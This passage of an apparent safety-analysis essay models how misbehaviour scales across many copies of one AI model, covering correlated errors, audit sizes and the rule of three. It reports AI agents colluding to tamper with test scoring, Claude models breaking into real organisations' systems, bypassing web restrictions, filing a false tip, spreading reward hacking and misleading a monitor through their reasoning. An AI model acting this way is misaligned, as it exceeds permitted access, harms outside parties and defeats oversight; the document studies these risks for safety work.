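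The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Dhayalkar never tested more than 10% stubborn agents, while Passaro and colleagues typically needed 16% at random positions. The tasks also differed. Agents in one study revised a degree of confidence, while those in the other had to match a partner's word. Whether 10% is enough also depends on what the operator needs, since blocking agreement is already a bad outcome if the group has to agree before it can act. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), which also planted saboteurs, found that groups mostly failed by not reaching a decision.

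Some groups go wrong without any deviant members. In Dhayalkar's tests with 12 real agents and no saboteurs, groups of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B ended with an average confidence in false claims of 0.73 and 0.79, respectively. Each exchange can push confidence up slightly, and these small shifts add up. Passaro and colleagues likewise found 15 settings in which a convention broke down with no committed agents. Counting deviant members cannot predict such outcomes, because every member contributes a little.

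### From simulations to deployed agents

Large groups of interacting agents already exist outside such simulations. Passaro and colleagues recount that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. We would need to know how many agents started the tampering, how many joined only because others had, and whether a smaller group would have done the same to place this case on the scale from worst-member to average-member outcomes.

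The simulations suggest that the threshold tends to be lower when messages travel further or deviant members have more contacts, and that a group may not recover after those members leave. They do not establish a specific threshold that an operator could rely on. Earlier experiments that Passaro and colleagues cite put the tipping point at 25% for people and between 2% and 67% for AI agents, depending on the model. Most of the agents also had only two options, whereas a deployed agent can ask a person, check a source or refuse to continue.

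*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) favors simple, transparent rules over language models because language models behave inconsistently in social simulations. That is sensible for studying people, but in a study of AI agents the inconsistencies are part of what should be measured, and fixed rules remove them. But the evidence from real language models comes mostly from small groups and from models that were no longer the most capable by late 2026. More capable models might not be safer in this respect, since De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tend to follow the majority more strongly than smaller ones from the same family.

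An operator who needs to know the threshold would have to measure it on a copy of the actual system, by planting deviant agents at several population sizes and in the best-connected positions. The operator would be wise to stay well below the measured threshold, because the number of deviant members varies by chance. Suppose the threshold is 44 out of 2,000, as in the simulated market, and members deviate independently. If each deviates with probability 1%, the chance of 44 or more deviating is about 1 in 500,000. At 2%, still below the threshold of 2.2%, the chance is 28%.

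## Correlated behaviour among copies of one model

The estimates for the simulated market assume that members deviate independently, but copies of one model often do not. Correlation can make a collective failure far less or far more likely than estimated, depending on how many members must deviate to cause it.

### Why copies fail together

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give three reasons why language-model agents are not independent voters. The models learned from much the same text, later training gave them similar biases, and similar prompts steer them towards the same starting point. The first two reasons apply fully to copies of one model, because their weights are identical. Copies also often use the same tools. However carefully they reason, if a search tool returns a wrong price, all the copies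 that rely on it will have that price.

Misbehaviour is correlated among copies of one model when they share a situation as well as weights. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the model misbehaves in situation $s$, which includes everything the instance has read and done so far. All copies have the same $q$, but each samples its own tokens, so copies in unrelated situations deviate independently and the formulas from reliability theory apply. When two copies are in the same situation, $q(s)$ is the same for both and may be close to 0 or 1, so if one misbehaves, the other probably will too.

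The worst member of a group of people may be someone who would do harm in many settings, but among copies of one model it is often an ordinary copy in an unusual situation. The false homicide tip in Philadelphia came from such a copy. Replacing such a copy with a fresh one does not help if the new one receives the same input.

### One rare situation, met separately or together

Suppose a model misbehaves 80% of the time in one rare situation and never in any other. On a given day, each copy has a 1 in 800 chance of meeting that situation, so its average rate of misbehaviour is

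$$\frac{1}{800} \times 0.8 = 0.001.$$

This is the same rate as in the password example. If 1,000 copies work on unrelated tasks, the chance that at least one misbehaves is again 63%, and it is practically impossible that most of them do.

If all 1,000 copies always share a situation, no copy misbehaves on 799 days out of 800, and about 800 copies misbehave on the remaining day. The chance that at least one copy misbehaves on a given day and the chance that a majority do are then both about 1 in 800, or 0.125%. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which the copies are split into ten teams of 100 and only teammates share a situation.

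| Deviant members needed | All situations separate | Ten teams of 100 | One shared situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1.2% | 0.125% |
| 3 | 8% | 1.2% | 0.125% |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million | 1.2% | 0.125% |
| 100 | less than 1 in 10^160 | about 1 in 14,000 | 0.125% |
| 501 | less than 1 in 10^1203 | less than 1 in 10^16 | 0.125% |

The expected number of deviant members is one per day in every column. Correlation concentrates the same amount of misbehaviour in fewer days, so a day with any failure is rarer but a mass failure is more likely. When harm requires a minimum number of deviant members, the effect of correlation depends on that number. Here, a shared situation lowers the risk if the minimum is five or fewer and raises it if the minimum is six or more.

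Giving every copy the same task therefore reduces the risk of a password leak, but the chance of a leak within a year is still 37%. The operator would also get little warning, since there is a 96% chance that nothing goes wrong in the first month. If the misbehaviour is deleting customers' files, the average damage is the same as when the copies face separate situations, but it all happens on one day, when staff may be unable to cope.

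However the members' failures depend on one another, the chance that at least one member fails is at least the highest individual risk and at most the sum of all the individual risks. If each of 1,000 members has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. An operator who knows only the average failure rate can therefore infer very little about the worst-member outcome in a population of this size.

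The average is more informative about a majority. Each day with a bad majority requires at least 501 deviant members, and there is only one per day on average, so such days cannot make up more than 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. This is an application of Markov's inequality, which for $D$ deviant members among $n$ with average failure rate $p$ gives

$$P(D \ge k) \le \frac{np}{k}.$$

The probability that a majority of members fail is at most about twice the average failure rate, however strongly the members are correlated. A low average rate therefore protects against a bad majority, though much less than the formula for independent members suggests.

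Copies in unrelated situations can also share a risk if the operator does not know how good the model is. Suppose that one model in 100 comes out of training with a flaw that makes it misbehave 10% of the time, and the other 99 never misbehave. For an operator who cannot tell which kind it has, the average rate is again 0.001. The chance that at least one of 1,000 copies misbehaves is now 1%, but if the flaw is present, about 100 copies will misbehave.

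### Effective sample size

Statisticians often describe dependence by asking how many independent members would give an equally precise average. If $N$ results each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1 + (N-1)\rho\right].$$

The mean of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent results would have variance $\sigma^2 / N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

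$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million members are worth no more than ten independent ones. In the example where all copies share one situation, any two both misbehave with probability $0.8^2/800 = 0.0008$, compared with $0.000001$ if they were independent. The correlation is therefore about 0.8, and the 1,000 copies are worth 1.25 independent ones.

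The effective sample size describes averages and can be badly misleading about extremes. For example, two populations of 1,000 copies might both have an average failure rate of 0.001 and a correlation of about 0.5, giving each an effective sample size of about two independent members.

In the first population, all misbehaviour comes from a shared situation that arises once in 500 days and makes each copy misbehave half the time. At least one copy misbehaves on 0.2% of days, as expected with two independent members. In the second, half of the misbehaviour comes from a shared fault that makes every copy misbehave on one day in 2,000, and the other half comes from unrelated situations. At least one copy misbehaves on 39% of days.

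Correlation describes pairs of members, and in the second population almost all of it comes from the shared fault, even though the scattered failures cause nearly all the days on which something goes wrong. Real deployments probably have both kinds of failure, so an operator should not simply put the effective sample size into the formula for a series system.

### Shared errors across models

Most measurements of shared errors compare different models, which should resemble one another less than copies do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two public sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. In the smaller set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger set, where most questions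 had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. More accurate models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance of being rejected by all of them. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20. Correlation makes this outcome more likely because firms tend to reject the same people.

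*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine models from seven families were wrong on the same questions. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6.

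The results show the same pattern as the rare-situation example. The table compares the results on the 1,000 questions with those expected from independent judges.

| Result for a question | Independent judges | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one judge wrong | 97% | 71% |
| Majority vote wrong | about 6% | 28% |
| All nine judges wrong | less than 0.1% | 5.1% |

The 97% is calculated from the judges' individual error rates, and the 6% comes from a simulation by Kohli that allows for some questions being harder than others. The vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two further sets of questions, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and another standard method, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the vote and the independent prediction.

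Even when a majority shares an error, some agents may avoid it. Yang and colleagues used a separate model to compare agents' arguments at the points where they diverged. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method recovered the right answer in about 65% of the cases where only a minority had found it. The method cannot recover an answer that no agent found.

If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

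$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this formula to 15 models judging whether claims were true. They read each model's judgement from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. With one method, the correlation was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Each model made many errors, so two models would often have been wrong together even without correlation.

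For rare misbehaviour, the second term of the formula is much larger than the first. If two copies each misbehave with probability 0.001 and are independent, both will misbehave once in a million trials. A correlation of 0.36 makes joint misbehaviour about 360 times as likely. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce joint misbehaviour by about 28%, so using different models might help more against rare misbehaviour than it did in these tests.

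A model's maker or family may not be the best guide to whether it fails independently of other models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used compression to compare the texts that 38 models wrote in response to the same open-ended prompts. Two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, so the space saved indicates how similar they are. The researchers also compressed scrambled versions of the texts to adjust for length and character frequency.

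Pairs of models whose texts shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions, although the relationship was modest. After accounting for structure, differences in meaning were not associated with fewer shared wrong answers. When Tieman and Markou chose teams of five models whose texts shared little structure, the teams' majority votes gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than those of other equally capable teams.

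These studies measured wrong answers to test questions, not harmful actions. They also gave every model the same question, whereas deployed copies may work on unrelated tasks. Their correlations therefore cannot serve as estimates for a real population. Copies given the same task are probably more correlated than the different models in these tests, and copies given separate tasks may be much less correlated.

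### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Some evidence about harmful actions comes from Anthropic's hacking exercises, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The company's July review found six such runs. In August, it found a seventh, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. In September, it published a longer assessment of the four incidents.

| Model | Runs | What happened | How the model described its target |
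|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It tried to abandon the task, then broke into an outsider's system | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | All four runs attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target | Real, but included in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious package and got into a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
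| Internal research model | 1 | It broke into an unrelated system, then stopped | A replica, until it recognised a real company |

In each run, one instance worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what had happened. The same outside partner built all the exercises, and none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. In two of the incidents, the intended target also became unreachable during the run.

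The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the misconfigured internet connection, not to a model deciding to break out. Anthropic took a similar view in July but revised it in September. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, but it now also blames the models' recklessness in pursuing a task and their biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

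Copies of one model can judge the same evidence very differently depending on their situation. When Anthropic showed other instances of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, those instances judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The instance in the incident had clearly recognised about 1% as real. It had the same weights, but it also had a long history of treating its surroundings as a simulation.

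Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points shortly before harmful actions, with an added reminder to leave other systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but 40% if it had taken three turns since the reminder. Copies of Opus 4.7, restarted during their attack, continued to access the real company's system in about 69% of trials. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

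When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The model had stopped in the original run, which made it seem the best behaved, but that may have been chance. One transcript is poor evidence of how other copies would act in the same situation.

To estimate how often the models would do such things, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside its limits. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because another model was trying to provoke misconduct. The models also took harmful actions only when they thought, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake.

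If the rates are roughly correct, how much safer the newer models are depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose 1,000 copies of one model face this situation and then act independently. With Mythos 5, most would take a severely harmful action. With Opus 5, about 310 would, so a harmful majority would be practically impossible, but at least one harmful action would still be almost certain. Even with ten copies of Opus 5, the chance of at least one harmful action would be about 98%.

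The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, repeatedly ran one exercise with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. UK AISI reports such actions in ten of 122 runs across several models, so the other models accounted for only one. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been much more prone to this behaviour, though most of its copies still behaved acceptably. If the copies had voted on what to do, the 21% would normally have lost, but if ten copies act separately, the chance that at least one does something unsanctioned is about 90%.

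Training can change the risk from every copy of a model at once. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised tasks that taught it to respect limits and accept failure. Employees found the version without this training more usable, and its safety results were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale where 1 is best.

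A monitor can also make the same error as the model it checks. In Anthropic's test, a monitor based on Opus 4.8 flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results. A second model is therefore a more independent check if it does not see the first model's reasoning.

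Anthropic's audits before release found milder forms of both faults but no sign of misconduct this severe. None of the audits included a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. An audit of many copies can still miss a situation in which most of them would misbehave.

### Why seven in 481 million is not a misbehaviour rate

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Dividing seven by 481 million gives about 1 in 69 million, which is not the probability that a copy of Claude misbehaves.

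Anthropic deliberately searched far beyond the hacking exercises, and the 481 million transcripts included training tasks, many other kinds of tests and logs from agents helping other agents. The first scan set aside about 98% of them, and in most of those an attack on an outside organisation was presumably impossible. One run may also have produced several transcripts, so they should not be counted as 481 million separate chances to misbehave.

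The apparent rate also depends on how widely one searches. In the July review it was six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The wider search made the rate almost 3,000 times lower, although the models were no safer. Adding millions of unrelated transcripts would lower it further.

The count of seven includes only severe cases, and it may be incomplete because the search missed one incident at first. Four of the seven runs came from a single exercise, so they are not independent evidence of how often such situations occur. The runs also involved four models, and in the simulated exercise the rate of harmful actions ranged from 12% to 82% across models.

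A useful estimate would multiply the chance of meeting a dangerous situation by the chance of misbehaving in it. The simulated exercise gives a rough idea of the second number for one kind of situation. Anthropic does not know the first number, which depends on how often the conditions behind these harmful actions arise in real use. In the example with the rare situation, the 80% is close to the result for Mythos 5, but the 1 in 800 is invented.

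A rate based only on hacking exercises would be more relevant to those exercises, but probably too high for ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such exercises as unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles. Developers also run them many thousands of times. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after testing, which helps explain why an incident from January went unnoticed until August.

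The error matters most when copies share a situation. The figure of 1 in 69 million implies a risk of about 1 in 69,000 for 1,000 copies. But if all of them faced a situation like the one in the AISI exercise, and each had a 21% chance of taking an unsanctioned action, at least one would almost certainly do so.

### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

The behaviour is not limited to hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of unintended action:

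- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for opening web pages.

Some of the cases involved websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less serious than the earlier break-ins. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model claimed in the homicide tip to have seen someone matching the description but left the name and contact fields empty.

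These cases seem closer to the example with separate situations than to the one with a shared situation. Instances doing different tasks ran into different obstacles, and some got around them. With many instances running, this would produce a low, steady rate of individual failures, whereas a shared fault would cause many failures at once. However, the report's examples alone do not show how often instances stopped when they met such obstacles.

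Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents every copy in those tests from bypassing limits on live sites, whatever its situation, but it also makes the tests less like real use. Copies that need the web for their work will still encounter real forms and restrictions.

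## What an audit of typical behaviour can certify

Before a company releases a model, it usually tests the model on a sample of tasks and reports how often the model misbehaved. This is a typical-case audit, and it is clean if the testers saw no misbehaviour. A clean audit shows that the failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the size of the audit, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. A few dozen clean trials can be enough to certify an average-member outcome, but certifying a worst-member outcome usually requires an audit many times larger than the deployment.

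### The rule of three

If a model fails each trial independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ trials are clean is $(1-p)^n$. For 100 trials, that chance is 37% if the model's failure rate is 1%, but only 0.6% if the rate is 5%. A clean audit of 100 trials is therefore weak evidence against a 1% failure rate.

The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which a clean audit would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate satisfies

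$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the exact version for software that reads amounts and other critical fields from financial documents. That version requires 29 clean trials to bring the limit below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

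These limits hold with 95% confidence, which means that an auditor who always uses the rule will set the limit too low in at most 5% of audits. The chance that a particular model is below its limit can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the model beforehand. Other confidence levels change only the constant. At 90% it is 2.3, so about 45 clean runs are enough for a limit of 5%, as GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) calculate for AI controllers in *CORE-RL*. If an audit covers ten kinds of misconduct and the ten limits must all hold together with 95% confidence, a simple correction raises the constant to 5.3.

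The best-known discussion of the problem is a 1983 medical article, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned doctors against concluding from zero complications that the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) lists reliability engineering and safety certification among the other fields where the same question arises.

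### How large the audit has to be

Suppose an operator plans to deploy $N$ actions, and any one failure would be a disaster. The chance of at least one failure is at most $Np$, so it stays below 5% if $Np \le 0.05$. After a clean audit of $n$ trials, the operator can assume only that $p \le 3/n$. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{3N}{n} \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge 60N.$$

The audit has to be about 60 times as large as the deployment. If actions are independent, the exact ratio is $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.95$, or 58.4 clean trials per deployed action, for any $N$. The next table gives the ratio for other levels of acceptable risk.

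| Highest acceptable chance of any failure | Clean trials needed per deployed action |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 |
| 50% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |

Even if an audit as large as the deployment finds no failures, the chance of a failure in deployment could still be as high as 95%. For the 1,000 instances that share a password, showing that the risk of a leak on a single day is at most 5% would take 58,400 instance-days of testing without a leak. Showing the same for a full year would take 21 million. Giving the password to ten instances instead of 1,000 would cut both figures by a factor of 100, and would probably be easier than the testing.

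The requirement falls quickly when harm takes more than one deviant member. For 1,000 independent members that each act once, these audits would keep the risk of a bad outcome at or below 5%:

| Deviant members needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58,400 |
| 3 | about 3,700 |
| 10 | about 550 |
| 501 | 5 |

Five trials are too few to base any decision on, but 30 are more than enough for a majority vote. They put an upper bound of 9.5% on each member's error rate. At that rate, the majority of 11 independent voters is wrong about once in 4,500 votes, and the majority of 1,000 is almost never wrong.

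Shared errors can make the figures for independent voters far too optimistic, but by Markov's inequality the chance of a wrong majority is still at most about twice the average error rate. That limit is 19% after 30 clean trials and 5% after 119, regardless of how many voters there are or how strongly they are correlated. Correlation also cannot raise the chance of at least one failure above $Np$, so 60 trials per action are still enough for a worst-member outcome. Both results require the audit's trials to be independent and to resemble the deployment. Under those conditions, an operator who moves from 1,000 instances to a million can keep the same audit for the vote but needs one a thousand times larger for the password.

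Software engineers ran into this limit long before there were AI agents. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) cite Littlewood and Strigini (1993) for the point that it takes very many trials to demonstrate a very small failure probability by testing. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli (1993) also concluded that testing could not establish such low rates for software on which lives depend.

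One can also average over the possible failure rates instead of guarding against the highest plausible one. If every rate seemed equally likely before the audit, the chance that the next $N$ actions are all clean after $n$ clean trials is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+N+1}.$$

This is about one half when the deployment is as large as the audit. Reaching 95% takes about 19 clean trials per action, which is a third of the earlier figure but still far more than one.

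### When a clean audit is strong evidence

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight widely used sets of test prompts. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, would put an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A clean result on the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, would lower that bound to 0.14%. These figures depend only on the sizes of the sets, and Kaur did not run any models on them.

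The danger is that a misbehaving model could pass the audit without a single failure, which Kaur calls false certification. The table shows how often this would happen.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of producing no failures on the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. The instances in the password example have the same failure rate, so each would usually pass a test of this size.

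Kaur nevertheless argues that critics have gone too far in treating such tests as nearly worthless. To measure what a clean result is worth, Kaur compares two hypotheses about the model, an elevated failure rate $p_u$ and an acceptable rate $p_s$ that is half as high. A clean audit of $n$ prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, a clean audit reduces the odds of the elevated rate against the acceptable one by a factor of about 14. With an elevated rate of 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. For any number of trials, one can therefore calculate the elevated rate below which a clean audit is too weak to be useful. If an audit can include at most 100,000 independent trials and must at least halve the odds to be useful, that rate is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular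 danger is that rare, because nobody has good estimates of the rates of catastrophic dangers.

Above a certain failure rate, a clean audit is stronger evidence than one observed failure for distinguishing a model with that rate from one with half that rate. Kaur calculates that this threshold is 0.13% for 520 prompts, and that at 1% the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. At that rate, a single failure also favours the safer model, because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts and one with half that rate about two or three times.

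The acceptable failure rate depends on whether the outcome is set by the average member or the worst one. A clean audit of 520 prompts is good evidence that a model fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1%, which is useful to know if copies of the model will vote on an answer. But if 1,000 copies each independently leak a password with probability 0.5%, the chance of at least one leak is 99.3%, compared with 99.996% at the higher rate. The system is unusable at either rate if a single leak is enough to compromise it, so distinguishing between the two rates does not help the operator.

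### What counts as a trial

All of these calculations use the number of independent trials, which can be much smaller than the number of prompts. GS and colleagues reset their simulator before every run and drew a new starting state and new random disturbances, so nothing carried over. Test prompts for language models are rarely independent in this way. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request tends to refuse the others.

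Suppose 520 prompts come from 26 templates with 20 versions each, and the model either passes all the versions of a template or fails them all. The audit then has only 26 independent trials. If the model fails none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 10.9%, instead of the 0.57% that 520 independent trials would give. Real clustering is weaker. Kaur gives an example with 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, in which an audit is as informative as one with about 29% as many independent prompts.

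Kaur also discusses Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model, which said that the model had given a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report did not say how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can lead to harm, which is between 0.3% and 3.1% with 95% confidence, but not the share of responses that are harmful, even though responses are what users receive. For a worst-member outcome with many instances, the share of prompts is arguably more useful, because a prompt that produces harm half the time will almost certainly do so at least once if enough copies receive it.

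That report at least gave a count and a total. In a preliminary review of nine documents in which AI companies described their models, Kaur found only one rate of harmful behaviour reported with an exact count and total. None of the nine gave the information needed to correct for clustering. If a company says "we observed no harmful outputs" without giving a total, the claim could rest on 30 trials, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 9.5%, or on 30,000, which would put it at 0.01%. The total also has to count real opportunities to misbehave, which is why seven break-ins in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts did not give a usable rate.

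Even if the counting is correct, an audit can bound the failure rate only in situations like those it tested. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

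For populations of agents, the more serious mismatch may be that auditors test instances one at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An auditor who tested only isolated agents could measure the 2% precisely but would underestimate the rate among agents with a cheating neighbour by a factor of about 20.

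### Forty clean responses

Some harms require an agent to complete several steps, such as setting up its own server, obtaining money and copying itself to the server. Complete successes are too rare to measure directly, so testers often start the agent at each step and check whether it completes it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked what a clean record in these tests implies about many attempts in deployment.

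The researchers used a published 2024 record of two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models trying a four-step task. Both models failed all ten trials at every step, so each had forty clean responses. The researchers then calculated how many attempts, each a single try at a single step, one could allow while keeping the chance of completing the whole task at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

| What a failed attempt does | Attempts covered by the forty clean responses |
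|---|---|
| Sends the agent back to the start | 169 |
| Leaves earlier progress intact | 10 |

Forty clean responses leave room for a success rate of 8.8% at each step. If a failure erases all progress, the agent has to pass four steps in a row, which at that rate happens with probability $0.088^4$, or about 1 in 16,600. Within $B$ attempts there are $B-3$ places where such a run could begin, so

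$$P(\text{task completed}) \le (B-3) \times 0.088^4,$$

which reaches 1% just after $B = 169$. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. With ten attempts the chance is about 0.8%, and with eleven it is already 1.2%.

The same record can therefore support very different deployments. If each instance works alone and gets one complete try, from the first step to its first failure, the forty responses cover 166 instances. But if the instances save their work in a shared folder and continue from where others stopped, ten attempts in total use up the allowance. Shared memory is common in agent systems, and adding it can invalidate an old audit even if the model does not change.

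Testing step by step also requires far fewer trials than testing complete runs. Showing directly that a complete run succeeds no more than once in 16,600 tries would take about 61,000 clean runs. But the step-by-step method assumes, without checking, that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely than the separate tests suggest. If some hidden condition instead decides whether the agent succeeds at everything or at nothing, the forty clean responses would limit the chance of a complete success only to 8.8%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a similar example, and also point out that the agent may find a route to the goal that skips the tested steps.

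### What an average hides

When an audit finds misbehaviour, its result is usually an average. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's figure is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The test designers ran each variant of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using.

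The table shows what five of the rates would imply for 101 runs, if every run had the same independent chance of cheating.

| Model | Cheating rate | At least one run of 101 cheats | Most runs cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 56% | less than 1 in 100 billion |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 67% | less than 1 in 100 billion |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 99.98% | less than 1 in 100 billion |
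| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | almost 100% | less than 1 in 100 billion |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | almost 100% | over 99% |

The first four models are equally good if only the majority matters, although their rates differ by a factor of more than 20. But if one deleted file is a disaster, none of the five is good enough to run 101 times without some other protection.

The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, an operator whose agents all do that kind of task would face a risk 25 times the published figure. With ten copies, the chance that at least one cheats would be 89% instead of 8%. Operators whose agents never do that task would face no risk. Looking at the scenarios one by one would help only a little, because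 a model that passes all five runs of one variant could still cheat in up to 45% of that variant's runs, by the exact form of the rule of three.

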